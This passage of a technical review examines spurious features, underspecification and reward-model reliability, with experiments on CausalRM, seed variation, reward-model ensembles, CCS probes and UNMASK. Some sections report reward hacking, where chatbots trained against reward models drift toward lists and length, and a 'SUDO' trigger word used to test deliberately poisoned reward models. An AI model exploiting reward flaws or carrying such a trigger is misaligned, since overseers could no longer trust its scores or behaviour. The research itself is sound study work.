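The training procedure does not enforce the theorem's second assumption, because it uses ordinary preference data with no environment labels and no term in the loss compares environments. The second predictor does not enforce it either, since it removes from the non-causal part whatever predicts the preference. In Account A of the invented pairs, length predicts the choice even after correctness is known, so moving length into the causal part lowers the loss. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that recovering causal mechanisms from purely observational preference data is still an open problem in general.

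In experiments on mathematics problems, CausalRM nevertheless chose the better response in 70.1% of pairs like those in training and 85.6% of pairs from other datasets, compared with 69.3% and 83.6% for the best competing method, which was given length as the feature to ignore. CausalRM's average score also varied less with response length. Its standard deviation across length groups was 0.03, compared with 0.09 for that method and 0.12 for another that was also given length.

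In a dialogue experiment, the researchers added a stock opening phrase to 80% of the preferred responses and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data. In the test data, they added it to both kinds of response with probability 30%. CausalRM's accuracy on data like the training set was 1.7 points lower than after training on clean data, while a standard reward model's was 11.4 points lower. The training labels alone could not have shown that the phrase was spurious, so the improvement probably comes from the method's inductive bias, including its limits on information.

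The researchers also edited the final answers to mathematics problems and left the rest of each response unchanged. They used 100 pairs from each of seven datasets for each direction of the change.

| Reward model | Score fell when a correct answer became wrong | Score rose when a wrong answer became correct |
|---|---|---|
| CausalRM | 86.1% | 86.6% |
| GoalRM | 70.1% | 70.9% |
| Standard | 65.0% | 63.7% |
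| InfoRM | 29.1% | 27.6% |

GoalRM and InfoRM are earlier methods that try to filter irrelevant information out of the representation. These results are good evidence that CausalRM's scores respond to the final answer, because they come from interventions rather than correlations. But the researchers chose to edit the final answer because they already knew it should matter, and they used the edits only for evaluation. An open question about history has no comparable boxed answer to change.

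## What repeated training runs show about equally accurate models

The theorems so far concern what unlimited data can determine. Real training uses a finite dataset and random starting values, so two runs on the same data can produce models that predict new examples from the training distribution equally well but behave differently on other data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many such models. In the paper, F* is the set of models whose average loss on new data from that distribution is close to the lowest possible. Developers cannot use held-out accuracy to choose among the members of F*, so arbitrary details of training determine which one they get.

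### Structural and underspecified failures

D'Amour and colleagues call a failure structural when the most accurate model on the training distribution has to use the spurious feature. They cite a skin lesion classifier that relied on the ink doctors leave around lesions they judge cancerous. The doctor may know things the photograph does not show, so a model that ignores the ink predicts the training labels less well. In use, the model would see lesions that no doctor has marked yet.

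In an underspecified failure, F* contains a model that relies only on genuine features, but nothing in the procedure selects it. Suppose that in every pair of a preference dataset the more correct response is also the longer one, and that annotators choose it 90% of the time. The data then fix the sum of the reward model's weights on correctness and length at log 9, or 2.20, but not how that sum is split between them.

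| Weight on correctness | Weight on length | Predicted choice of the correct, longer response | Predicted choice of a correct but shorter response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.20 | 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1.10 | 1.10 | 90% | 50% |
| 0 | 2.20 | 90% | 10% |

All three models have the same loss on held-out pairs, no matter how many pairs are used. But a few pairs in which the features disagree would be enough to tell the models apart. If annotators chose the correct but shorter response in 16 of 20 such pairs, the best weights would be 1.79 for correctness and 0.41 for length. Under the model that uses only length, that result would have a probability of less than one in a trillion.

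Accounts A, B and C are harder to separate because 3,250 of their 10,000 pairs already disagree. Those pairs determine the weights, but more of them would not show which account is true. Under Account A, the failure is structural because a model that ignores length predicts the choices less well, so every training run would find roughly the same weights.

Removing a feature and retraining is therefore a rough way to tell the failures apart. D'Amour and colleagues tried this with a model that predicts kidney injury from hospital records. When they shifted the time of day in the records, the model's predictions changed by different amounts for different seeds. A version trained without any timestamps did equally well on held-out data, so the model did not need the time of day to reach that accuracy. However, the test does not show which feature to keep. In the invented dataset, a developer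 could remove either length or correctness without losing accuracy.

### Two models simple enough to analyse

The same ambiguity arises in epidemic forecasting. In a standard model of infectious disease, infected people pass on the infection at a rate β and stay infectious for D days. While almost everyone is susceptible, cases grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give growth of about 22% a day, but the first epidemic peaks with 30% of the population infected at once and the second with 4.5%. D'Amour and colleagues found that the fitted forecast depended on the initial value of D used in fitting.

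Their theoretical example is a neural network with one hidden layer,

$$f_W(x) = \theta^{\mathsf T}\sigma(Wx)$$

where σ is a fixed nonlinear function. The matrix W contains random numbers that training never changes, and training fits only θ. When the network has at least as many hidden units as training examples, many choices of θ can fit the examples exactly, and the procedure takes the smallest.

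D'Amour and colleagues calculated that, as the number of examples, the number of inputs and the width of the network grow in proportion, two networks with different random weights W come to have the same error on new data from the training distribution. Their predictions still differ about as much as that error allows. A small shift of the inputs can roughly triple either network's error while leaving the other's almost unchanged. They chose the shift specifically to hurt one network, so the calculation does not show that ordinary inputs would expose the difference.

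### Retraining with only the seed changed

D'Amour and colleagues tested whether such differences matter in practice by training the same model repeatedly and changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. They confirmed that the copies had nearly equal held-out scores and then ran stress tests, which check for behaviour that an application requires but held-out data do not measure. They looked for variation in the copies' stress-test results that was large, hard to predict from the held-out score, and too systematic to be sampling noise.

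Fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A larger model, first trained on 300 million other images, was more accurate, but its accuracy still varied across 30 copies, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points on ordinary photographs and 1.9 points on photographs with altered contrast.

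For text, the researchers trained the language model BERT from scratch five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times, giving 100 models for each task. In one task, the models rated how similar two sentences were, and their ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.87 to 0.90. The stress test compared each model's similarity ratings for "a doctor is walking" with "a man is walking" and with "a woman is walking", and repeated this for other professions. The difference between the two ratings is the model's gender gap for that profession. Depending on the model, the correlation between this gap and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Across models, the strength of that correlation was only weakly related to the held-out score (rank correlation 0.21), so choosing the most accurate model would not reliably have avoided the stereotypes.

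A genetic example is closest to the invented preference pairs. Some genetic variants almost always occur together, so data from one population can hardly show which of them matters. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure that used different representatives of each such group of variants. The predictors did about equally well on British people, but their accuracy varied far more on people of other backgrounds. The rank correlation between their accuracy on British people and on the others was 0.135.

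The evidence is weaker in some of their other tests. Ten copies of a skin-condition classifier differed in accuracy on particular skin types, but the variation was hard to explain as sampling noise for only one of the four types examined. But changing the seed explores only a small part of F*, so D'Amour and colleagues think their method underestimates the problem. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes a more direct search that trains models to rely on different features that all fit the data.

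Later work found similar instability. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023), researchers fine-tuned vision models with five seeds each, changing only the order of the training examples, and tested them on three unfamiliar kinds of image. In the two setups that generalized best, most seeds did well on all three, but one or two did much worse. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) used simulations to show that variation between seeds also increases the evidence needed to claim that one medical imaging model beats another.

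### Reward models that agree until something optimizes against them

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, applied the test to reward models. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each version five times on human preferences, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The largest models averaged 71.4% held-out accuracy on summaries of Reddit posts (standard deviation 0.8 points) and 69.2% on dialogues with an assistant (standard deviation 0.6 points).

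The researchers then used each reward model to select the summary it scored highest from many written by the same language model, a procedure called best-of-n. For the largest reward models, choosing from 64 summaries instead of taking one at random raised the selecting model's own score by 2.21 points on average. The gain was 1.96 points when the same summaries were scored by reward models with the same pretraining but a different fine-tuning seed, and 1.68 points when they were scored by models with different pretraining. Changing the fine-tuning seed therefore removed about a ninth of the apparent gain, and changing the pretraining run as well brought the total loss to about a quarter, compared with a fifth for the smallest models.

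Two of the largest reward models with different pretraining picked the same summary out of 64 only 26% of the time, compared with 43% for models that shared their pretraining. These figures may exaggerate the disagreement, because the best two summaries can be almost equally good. Reinforcement learning made the reward models' rankings of the chatbot's outputs agree less and less, especially when the penalty for moving away from the starting model was small.

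Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, report that ten reward models trained on the same 50,000 or so pairs gave noticeably different scores to the same responses. The gap between two responses' scores also varied from model to model, so the models did not merely differ by a constant. But the ten models were final layers on top of one shared network, which the researchers froze after partly training it, so the experiment gives little evidence of how much full retraining would change a reward model. The paper also does not compare the ten models' held-out accuracy.

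Differences between trained chatbots are harder to interpret than differences between scores. *Why2Speak* (2026) ran reinforcement learning three times with the same reward and different seeds, and one measured effect was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 across the runs. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports that a more accurate reward model can produce a worse chatbot within a fixed training budget if its scores vary too little. A difference between two chatbots may therefore come from the reinforcement learning rather than the features their reward models use.

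None of these later studies repeats the full design of Eisenstein and colleagues, which needs several pretraining runs. *PolyPythias* (2025) has since provided language models in five sizes, with ten pretraining runs per size, that researchers could fine-tune into reward models.

### Averaging the models

If reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores should cancel some of those mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles of five reward models. Bradley–Terry scores include an arbitrary constant that can differ between models, which would make the median or minimum score across models meaningless. The researchers therefore added a small penalty that pulled the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

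The table shows how often the response picked by the largest reward models beat one from the starting model, as scored by an even larger reward model.

| Response chosen by | Summaries, best of 64 | Dialogues, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model (average) | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Mean of five, same pretraining | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Mean of five, different pretraining | 90.0% | 81.6% |

The judge was trained on the same preference data, so it may share the ensembles' mistakes. A separate language model not trained on those data also preferred the ensembles' choices over those of single models.

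Ensembles also helped in reinforcement learning. When the researchers cut the penalty for moving away from the starting model by two thirds, using mid-sized reward models on the summary task, the judge's score fell from 1.51 to 1.43 with a single reward model but rose from 1.85 to 2.04 with the mean of five reward models that had different pretraining.

Pretraining five models is expensive. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), later designs save money by sharing one network among several final layers or by adding small trainable modules to it. Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that these designs lose some of the diversity that makes ensembles useful.

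### Mistakes that every model shares

Even the ensembles with different pretraining rewarded some features that people probably did not want. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble, about half of the chatbot's answers were lists, and training against each of three of its members alone had the same result. Summaries roughly doubled in length. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves the chatbot's outputs far from the preference data, where all the reward models extrapolate wrongly in the same way.

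*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that disagreement among judges cannot reveal errors they all share. The paper writes judge j's score for a response as the response's true quality q, plus a constant for the prompt, plus an error e_j. Replacing q with q + h and every e_j with e_j − h, where h is any function of the response that averages zero for the prompt, leaves every score unchanged, and therefore every disagreement. If h is a bonus for length, the same scores could mean that longer responses are better or that all the judges overrate them. Ferrara and colleagues' model of annotators has the same limitation, since votes do not determine the bias that all annotators share.

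Adding judges does not help much if their errors are correlated. With J judges whose errors have equal variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of the mean error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right)$$

If judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five judges reduces the variance to 60% of a single judge's, and averaging 100 reduces it only to 50.5%. Banerjee and colleagues propose penalising the chatbot more for changing its behaviour where reward models disagree, and prove that this lowers the risk of ending up worse than the starting model. But their proof assumes that each score's error is independent and averages zero, so it doesn't cover reward models that share a preference for lists or length.

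Variation between seeds is thus good evidence that the data and the training procedure did not fully determine which features a model would use. Agreement is not evidence that a feature is genuine, because models also agree when the failure is structural or when they share an inductive bias. Variation also does not show which model is right. In the invented dataset where length and correctness always coincide, one seed might put all the weight on correctness and another all of it on length, and averaging the two models would still give length half the weight. D'Amour and colleagues warn that averaging the models in F* may do worse than carefully choosing one, which requires a criterion suited to the application.

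Making the models agree has the same limitation. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) proposes ways to reduce disagreement between the predictions of models with similar accuracy, which it calls a Rashomon set. One way uses validation data to find and correct models that are biased near a given example. If the validation pairs came from the invented dataset, none would include a correct but shorter response, so they could not show which models to correct.

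Afrin and Shihab conclude that detecting a shared error requires further assumptions or an outside measure of quality. One noisy measure is not enough, because its noise cannot be distinguished from an error that all the judges share. They show that two measures are enough if their errors are independent of each other and of the judges' errors, and they suggest using different kinds of measure, such as an exact answer checker and a judge from outside the ensemble.

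## Experiments on methods that are told nothing about the spurious feature

The simplest way to test a method that claims to find the genuine feature unaided is to swap which feature is genuine and run the method again. Lin and colleagues did this with their two datasets of coloured digits. Colour matches the label in 85% of the training images in both datasets, and shape matches it in 75%, so a method given only images and labels receives the same data whichever feature is genuine.

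### One model for two opposite datasets

Lin and colleagues tried three methods that are not given environments: ordinary training, EIIL and learning from failure (LfF). LfF trains a deliberately biased model, then trains a second model with extra weight on the examples the first gets wrong. For comparison, they also ran IRM with the recorded environments.

The spurious feature matches the label in only 10% of test images. When shape is the genuine feature, a model that always follows colour would therefore score 10%, and one that always follows shape would score 75%. When colour is the genuine feature, these models would score 85% and 10% respectively. Scores between these extremes give a rough estimate of how often a model follows colour when colour and shape point to different labels. The estimates in the last two columns assume that the model follows the two features whenever they agree.

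| Method | Accuracy, shape genuine | Accuracy, colour genuine | Sides with colour, shape genuine | Sides with colour, colour genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% | 93% | 93% |
| LfF | 21.2% | 74.2% | 83% | 86% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% | 12% | 10% |
| IRM, recorded environments | 66.4% | 84.7% | 13% | over 99% |

Each method without environments follows colour about equally often in both datasets when the two features conflict, so it has learned nearly the same model twice. Only IRM follows a different feature when the genuine feature changes. The other methods could not do well on both tests by following colour only some of the time. A model that followed colour in 46% of conflicts would score 45% on both tests, which is worse than random guessing.

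The methods fail in different cases because they are biased towards different features. Ordinary training tends to use the stronger predictor, colour. EIIL treats the stronger predictor as spurious, so it discards colour even when the label depends on colour. Its training accuracy on the second dataset was 74.0%, about what shape alone would give.

LfF assumes that a weak model learns the spurious feature first. This assumption should have led it to shape, as it did EIIL, but LfF still followed colour. Lin and colleagues do not say why. LfF may have given too little extra weight to the images the weak model got wrong. If the weak model follows colour, those images must count about 1.9 times as much as the rest in training the second model before shape becomes the stronger predictor.

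### Any yes-or-no feature can pass a consistency test

The digit datasets have labels, but some researchers have tried to find out what a language model knows without using any, by looking for a property that only knowledge would have. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) examines a leading method of this kind, contrast-consistent search (CCS).

CCS takes a yes-or-no question, such as whether cats are mammals, and writes it out twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". It records the language model's activations for each text, which are the numbers in one of its intermediate layers. It then trains a probe, a small classifier that converts activations into a probability that the text is true. If p⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" text and p⁻ the probability for the "No" text, the loss for one question is

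$$\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min\{p^+, p^-\}^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term penalises a probe that answers 50% to everything. The developers of CCS argued that few features of a language model other than knowledge would satisfy both requirements.

Farquhar and colleagues proved that, for every yes-or-no feature of the questions, a probe that outputs that feature can reach the lowest possible loss. For example, a probe could output p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when a question has an even number of words, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 when it has an odd number. Both terms of the loss are then zero for every question. A set of 1,000 questions has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such features, all with the same loss.

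A second theorem covers probes that give probabilities between 0 and 1. If a probe gives p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2 for a question, its answer is "yes". Replacing each probability by one minus itself gives 0.1 and 0.8, which changes the answer to "no". The first term of the loss is 0.01 in both cases. The second term is also unchanged if the loss treats "yes" and "no" symmetrically, as it does after Farquhar and colleagues correct the original formula. The answers to any set of questions can therefore be flipped without changing the loss.

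The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that CCS will find them. Real probes are too simple to express every feature, and their outputs never reach exactly 0 or 1. The probe that training returns depends on inductive biases, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments to see what those biases favour.

They gave Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, film reviews to classify as positive or negative. On the unmodified reviews, CCS did well, and so did two standard unsupervised techniques: principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the activations vary most, and k-means, which sorts them into two clusters. The researchers then added the word "Banana" to the end of half of the reviews, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy at classifying the reviews fell to chance, 50%. PCA and k-means now separated "Banana" from "Shed", and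 so did many of the 50 CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy. The 50 probes differed only in their random starting values.

A more realistic test replaced the random words with a character's opinion. Each prompt introduced Alice as an expert whom everyone copies and stated whether she thought the review was positive. The researchers chose her opinion at random. All three techniques predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. With a language model trained to follow instructions, this pattern was clear only when the prompt repeated the opinion several times. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes might not track Alice's beliefs, because a feature that detects whether two words in the prompt match would give the same result.

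In another test, Alice never stated an opinion on the text in question. The prompt's earlier examples showed her answering correctly except when the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for companies but were accurate on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the right answer.

The researchers also compared three natural prompts for a set of questions about common misconceptions. Accuracy was higher when the prompt included an instruction to read each question literally. Such an instruction should not matter to a method that detects what a model knows, and there is no principled way to choose the right prompt.

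CCS also uses side information that does not appear in its loss formula. Whether a text ends in "Yes" or "No" is itself a prominent feature, so the method first subtracts the average activations of each kind of text. Somebody had to recognise that feature as a distraction to remove it. CCS also cannot determine which of its two groups of answers is the true one. To decide, its developers assume that the correct assignment is more than 50% accurate, which requires reference answers.

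Farquhar and colleagues expected later methods to ignore distractions as crude as "Banana", but to keep confusing a model's knowledge with the beliefs of a person it simulates, since those beliefs can be consistent too. Methods published in 2026 that name no bias in advance mostly use signals other than consistency, such as a classifier's mistakes, its response to edits, or a second language model's judgement.

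### Mistakes as a sign of the minority group

In datasets with a strong spurious feature, the examples in which that feature misleads form a minority group. In Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs, most waterbirds appear in front of water, so waterbirds in front of land are a minority. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for isolating these groups without group labels by building a tree. A first classifier predicts the class. Examples it gets right go to an "easy" branch and the others to a "hard" branch. In the next round of training, the model learns to predict both the class and the branch, and the method can then split the branches again.

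The paper's theorem gives the share of minority examples among the first classifier's mistakes:

$$P(\text{minority} \mid \text{mistake}) = \frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho + (1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

Here ρ is the share of examples in which the spurious feature fits the class, and ε is the share in which the classifier departs from that feature. With ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, the values Garg and colleagues use for Waterbirds, minority examples make up 72% of the mistakes but only 5% of the data. If ε were 0.20, the minority share of mistakes would fall to 17%.

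The hard branches received 82% of the landbirds photographed on water, 73% of the blond men in CelebA and 47% of the benign skin lesions with no patch in the picture. The method also isolated 84% of the digits whose colour conflicted with their label.

These are good results for a method without group labels, but they depend on the assumption that the classifier learns the spurious feature first, which Garg and colleagues call simplicity bias and state openly. The assumption matters because if colour were the genuine feature, as in the digit swap, the tree would send the same images to the hard branch, but they would be mislabeled images rather than a neglected group.

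### Edits that should make no difference

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) applies a different signal to reward models. The paper calls a feature unstable if it helps predict preferences but changes sharply under edits that preserve meaning. The researchers made three kinds of edit:

- GPT-4o, a language model, paraphrased the words to which the reward model's score was most sensitive, repeatedly if necessary, until the model's preference flipped.
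- A stock warning that the response might be harmful followed the better response, and an assurance that it was safe followed the worse one.
- A meaningless trigger word, "SUDO", appeared in the prompt. This edit tests models whose training data somebody has deliberately poisoned so that the word reverses their preferences.

To find the features responsible, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts a model's activations into a long list of numbers, most of them zero for any given text and each ideally corresponding to one concept. They measured the absolute difference in each number between the two responses in every pair, and called a number unstable if its average difference shifted by more than a threshold after the edits. A classifier given these differences detected flipped preferences much better than one given the raw activations.

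Comparing absolute differences can miss some changes. If a number is 0.7 higher for the better response before the edit and 0.6 higher for the worse one afterwards, the measured shift is only 0.1, even though the response with the higher number has changed. To correct the scores, the researchers therefore measured each response separately, ranked the numbers by how much they rose after the edits, and turned down those that had risen most. This method and a learned correction both substantially reduced wrong preferences on tests of harmlessness and factual accuracy, without retraining the reward model.

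No one told the method which feature was spurious, but the edits supplied much of that information. The paper's definition requires that people would prefer the same response before and after the edit. This is reasonable for a synonym but less obvious for a warning, because a reader who does not know the answer might sensibly trust a response less if it comes with a warning that it may mislead.

The choice of edits also limits what the method can find. Adding a sentence of similar length to both responses barely changes the difference in their lengths, so the method could treat a number that tracks length as stable. Detecting the problem would require edits that change this difference, and somebody would have to suspect length before making them.

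### A language model as the judge of what the task needs

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses a language model to propose possible spurious features. It shows the model batches of training examples without their labels and asks for surface patterns that are common but "not logically necessary" for the task. The model must write each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text, which makes the patterns easy to count and check.

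The main experiment used MNLI, a dataset for classifying whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The language model proposed 625 patterns, and removing duplicates and faulty code left 172. Statistical tests, repeated on separate data, selected 10 that predicted a label. These included known faults of the dataset, such as a tendency for one sentence to be labeled as following from another when the two share many words.

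A pattern can predict the label in the data without a classifier using it, so UNMASK next tests whether a trained classifier does. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the relation between the sentences, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the relation is unchanged. If the classifier's probability for the label associated with the pattern falls, Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that the classifier depends on the pattern. Removing word overlap lowered this probability by up to 15 percentage points. BERT depended on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa, a similar model with stronger pretraining, on six. Having "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second multiplied the odds of a contradiction label by ten, but neither classifier met the test for depending on this pattern.

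UNMASK then uses the patterns as group labels. The most successful way of using them raised BERT's accuracy on HANS, a test set in which word overlap misleads, from 52.4% to 65.0%. On a dataset of online comments labeled as toxic or not, worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, slightly above the 70.1% that earlier work achieved with hand-made group labels. Groups built from simple word statistics reached 68.2% with the same statistical tests. Under another training method, word statistics did better than UNMASK, with 69.3% against 66.0%.

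The side information enters through the question put to the language model. Judging what is "not logically necessary" requires knowledge of what the task is for, which the model has from its training. Qwen3-32B adds another judgement when it decides whether an edit has preserved the meaning. Ravuru and Srivastava audited 100 accepted edits and found that 94 had kept the correct label, so this judgement appears reliable on their data. They acknowledge that an edit cannot hold everything else fixed, and that removing several patterns at once overstates the effect of each.

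The judgement is more debatable for toxic comments. The pattern with the largest effect was derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid", whose removal lowered the predicted probability of toxicity by 66.8 points. UNMASK treats this pattern as spurious, but many people would consider insults part of what makes a comment toxic. Ravuru and Srivastava take the opposite view of sentiment words in film reviews. The statistical tests again selected words such as "awful" and "brilliant", but the classifier did not depend on any of the 13 patterns they could test. They say this is to be expected, because sentiment words are what the task measures.

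The first stages of UNMASK were also run on RewardBench 2, a set of preference data for evaluating reward models. Length and formatting predicted the label in a subset that tests focus, and markdown headers did so in a subset on factual accuracy. In the safety subset, apologetic refusals predicted the label every time they occurred. No reward model was tested, so these findings describe only the data. A developer may well want a chatbot to refuse harmful requests, so the refusal pattern could reflect the intended construct. In the subset on following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate patterns passed the tests. The subset may have no such patterns, or the system may be unable to express them, because code that checks surface features cannot capture properties such as flattery.

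### Choosing among the trained models

A method that trains without side information may still need it afterwards to decide which trained model to keep. Locatello and colleagues studied this problem for disentangled representations, in which each number should track one underlying factor. They trained 14,400 models, one for each combination of six methods, eight image datasets, six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds. Every method used the same network architecture, to isolate the effect of the penalties.

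These methods add random noise to each representation during training. Most penalties reduced the dependence between the numbers in the noisy version, as intended. But researchers normally use the version without noise, and in that version stronger penalties often left the numbers more dependent on one another.

The random seed and the strength of the penalty mattered more than the choice of method, and Locatello and colleagues found no reliable way to recognise good models without the true factors. Reusing settings that worked well on one dataset was not a reliable way to pick good models on another. All the measures of disentanglement in the study also need the true factors. Some require changing one factor while observing the representation, and the rest compare the representation with known factor values. The measures did not always agree.

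Just train twice (JTT) retrains a model with extra weight on its earlier mistakes. According to Garg and colleagues, JTT and EIIL need no group labels for training but use them on the validation data. These labels let a developer pick the settings that work best for the minority group, so they reveal which feature is spurious. Garg and colleagues instead use the groups their own tree predicts. They report that the resulting estimate of worst-group accuracy closely tracked the true value on their benchmarks, but they needed the group labels to check that.

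There may also be too few group labels to help. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, compared five ways of correcting image classifiers when data are scarce and the spurious correlation is very strong in both the training and validation data. Earlier evaluations often had plenty of minority examples for validation. They found that choosing models and settings became unreliable without those examples.

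Suppose, for example, that the validation data contain five images from the minority group, and one model classifies 60% of such images correctly while another classifies 80%. If their mistakes are independent, the worse model has a 36% chance of scoring at least as well as the better one.

Four of the five methods need group labels for training too. Delzer and Bender ran each of these once with the true labels and once with labels from spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy). For each image, SpRAy maps the regions that influenced the classifier's output, then it clusters the maps to reveal the classifier's different strategies. It had trouble with complex features and very small minority groups. The fifth method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, was the most consistently effective. It adds edited images to the training data and needs no group labels, but the edited images need class labels,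 which requires judging whether each edit changed the class.

A person could instead inspect a model's explanations for anything suspicious. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested this with classifiers deliberately trained to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. Maps of the influential image regions usually highlighted a tag in images that contained it, but maps of images without the tag did not reliably reveal the problem. The maps also tended to highlight tags for models that did not use them.

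Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Participants who had not been warned about possible spurious signals did not reject a classifier that had one. Their median rating was 4 without any explanation and 3 with each of three kinds of explanation. Among participants who were warned, only those who saw scores for named concepts rejected the classifier, with a median rating of 2. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that domain expertise is needed to decide whether a signal is spurious.

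### When the built-in preference fits the data

A built-in preference still helps whenever the data happen to suit it, and Lin and colleagues' simulations with EIIL show how close the match must be. Each simulated example has a time, one genuine feature whose link with the label is constant, and one spurious feature whose link with the label is weaker in the second half of the period. The table gives accuracy in the worst of four test environments.

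| Genuine feature matches the label | Spurious feature matches the label, on average | Ordinary training | EIIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 57.3% | 16.8% |
| 90% | 90% | 42.0% | 46.7% |
| 80% | 85% | 25.8% | 49.2% |
| 90% | 95% | 23.4% | 53.8% |
| 80% | 90% | 15.1% | 56.4% |
| 80% | 95% | 7.6% | 59.4% |

EIIL is most useful where ordinary training performs worst. It does better than ordinary training, often by a wide margin, unless the genuine feature is a stronger predictor than the spurious one.

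Natural data often resemble the lower rows. On the satellite images of Africa, EIIL scored 64.8%, compared with 58.3% for ordinary training and 61.7% for LfF. EIIL also did better than ZIN, which had climate variables as extra information. Lin and colleagues suspect that EIIL's reference model had learned the spurious features, as the method requires. On new data from the training continents, however, EIIL scored 72.6% and ordinary training 75.9%.

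The preference fits other natural datasets less well. On the CelebA smiling task, EIIL's worst-case accuracy was 50.5%, only slightly above the 47.6% of ordinary training, and LfF's was 44.4%. On house prices, EIIL's worst-case squared error was 1.39, about twice the 0.67 of ordinary training. Lin and colleagues could tell the successes from the failures because they had labeled images from Africa and prices for houses built after the training period. A developer with comparable data before training could use them to choose the method, but the data would then be side information too.

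## Edited responses, written reasons and a stated intention

Accounts A, B and C fit the same 10,000 preference pairs, so the pairs cannot show whether annotators respond to correctness, length or both. An editor can find out by rewriting the responses and asking annotators to choose between the new versions.

### What editing reveals about the three accounts

Suppose that for each pair, the editor tosses one coin to decide which response will be more correct and another to decide which will be longer. The more correct response will then be the longer one in about half of the pairs.

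Under Account A, correctness affects quality and length does not. Annotators choose the better response, which is the more correct one in 75% of pairs. The longer response is also the more correct one in half of the pairs. It is chosen 75% of the time in that half and 25% of the time in the other, so overall it is chosen 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 50% of the time.

Account B reverses the roles, so the longer response wins 85% of the time and the more correct one wins 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 50%.

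Under Account C, annotators weigh both features. A response that is both more correct and longer wins 94.4% of the time. If one response is more correct and the other is longer, the more correct one wins 34.6% of the time and the longer one 65.4%. Over all the edited pairs, the more correct response therefore wins 0.5 × 0.944 + 0.5 × 0.346 = 64.5% of the time, and the longer one wins 0.5 × 0.944 + 0.5 × 0.654 = 79.9%.

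| | Unedited, any account | Edited, A | Edited, B | Edited, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The more correct response wins | 75% | 75% | 50% | 64.5% |
| The longer response wins | 85% | 50% | 85% | 79.9% |
| The more correct response wins when it is the shorter one | 34.6% | 75% | 15% | 34.6% |

The accounts differ most in the last row, so a small experiment is enough to tell them apart. In 20 edited pairs where the more correct response is the shorter one, the more correct response should win about 15 times under Account A, about 7 under Account C and about 3 under Account B. If Account C were true, it would win 15 or more times in about 3 of every 10,000 such experiments.

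### Edits that change more than one feature

These figures assume that the editor can change length without changing anything else. Suppose the editor lengthens answers by adding a worked check, which makes the longer response more correct in 60% of edited pairs instead of 50%. Under Account A, the longer response then wins 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 55% of the time. The editor would wrongly attribute the effect of the added check to length.

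Language models now do much of this editing, and they introduce changes of their own. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) measures how strongly a reward model's score depends on a given attribute, and shows that imperfect rewrites can badly bias the estimate. It therefore rewrites each response twice. Suppose that lengthening a response raises its score by 0.3, and that any rewriting by the language model adds 0.4 by making the prose smoother. The longer version then scores 0.7 more than the original. If the language model shortens the longer version again, both rewrites have the smoother prose, and the difference between their scores is the correct 0.3. This works only if the language model makes the same unintended changes in both directions, and it does not separate length from the content that any longer answer contains.

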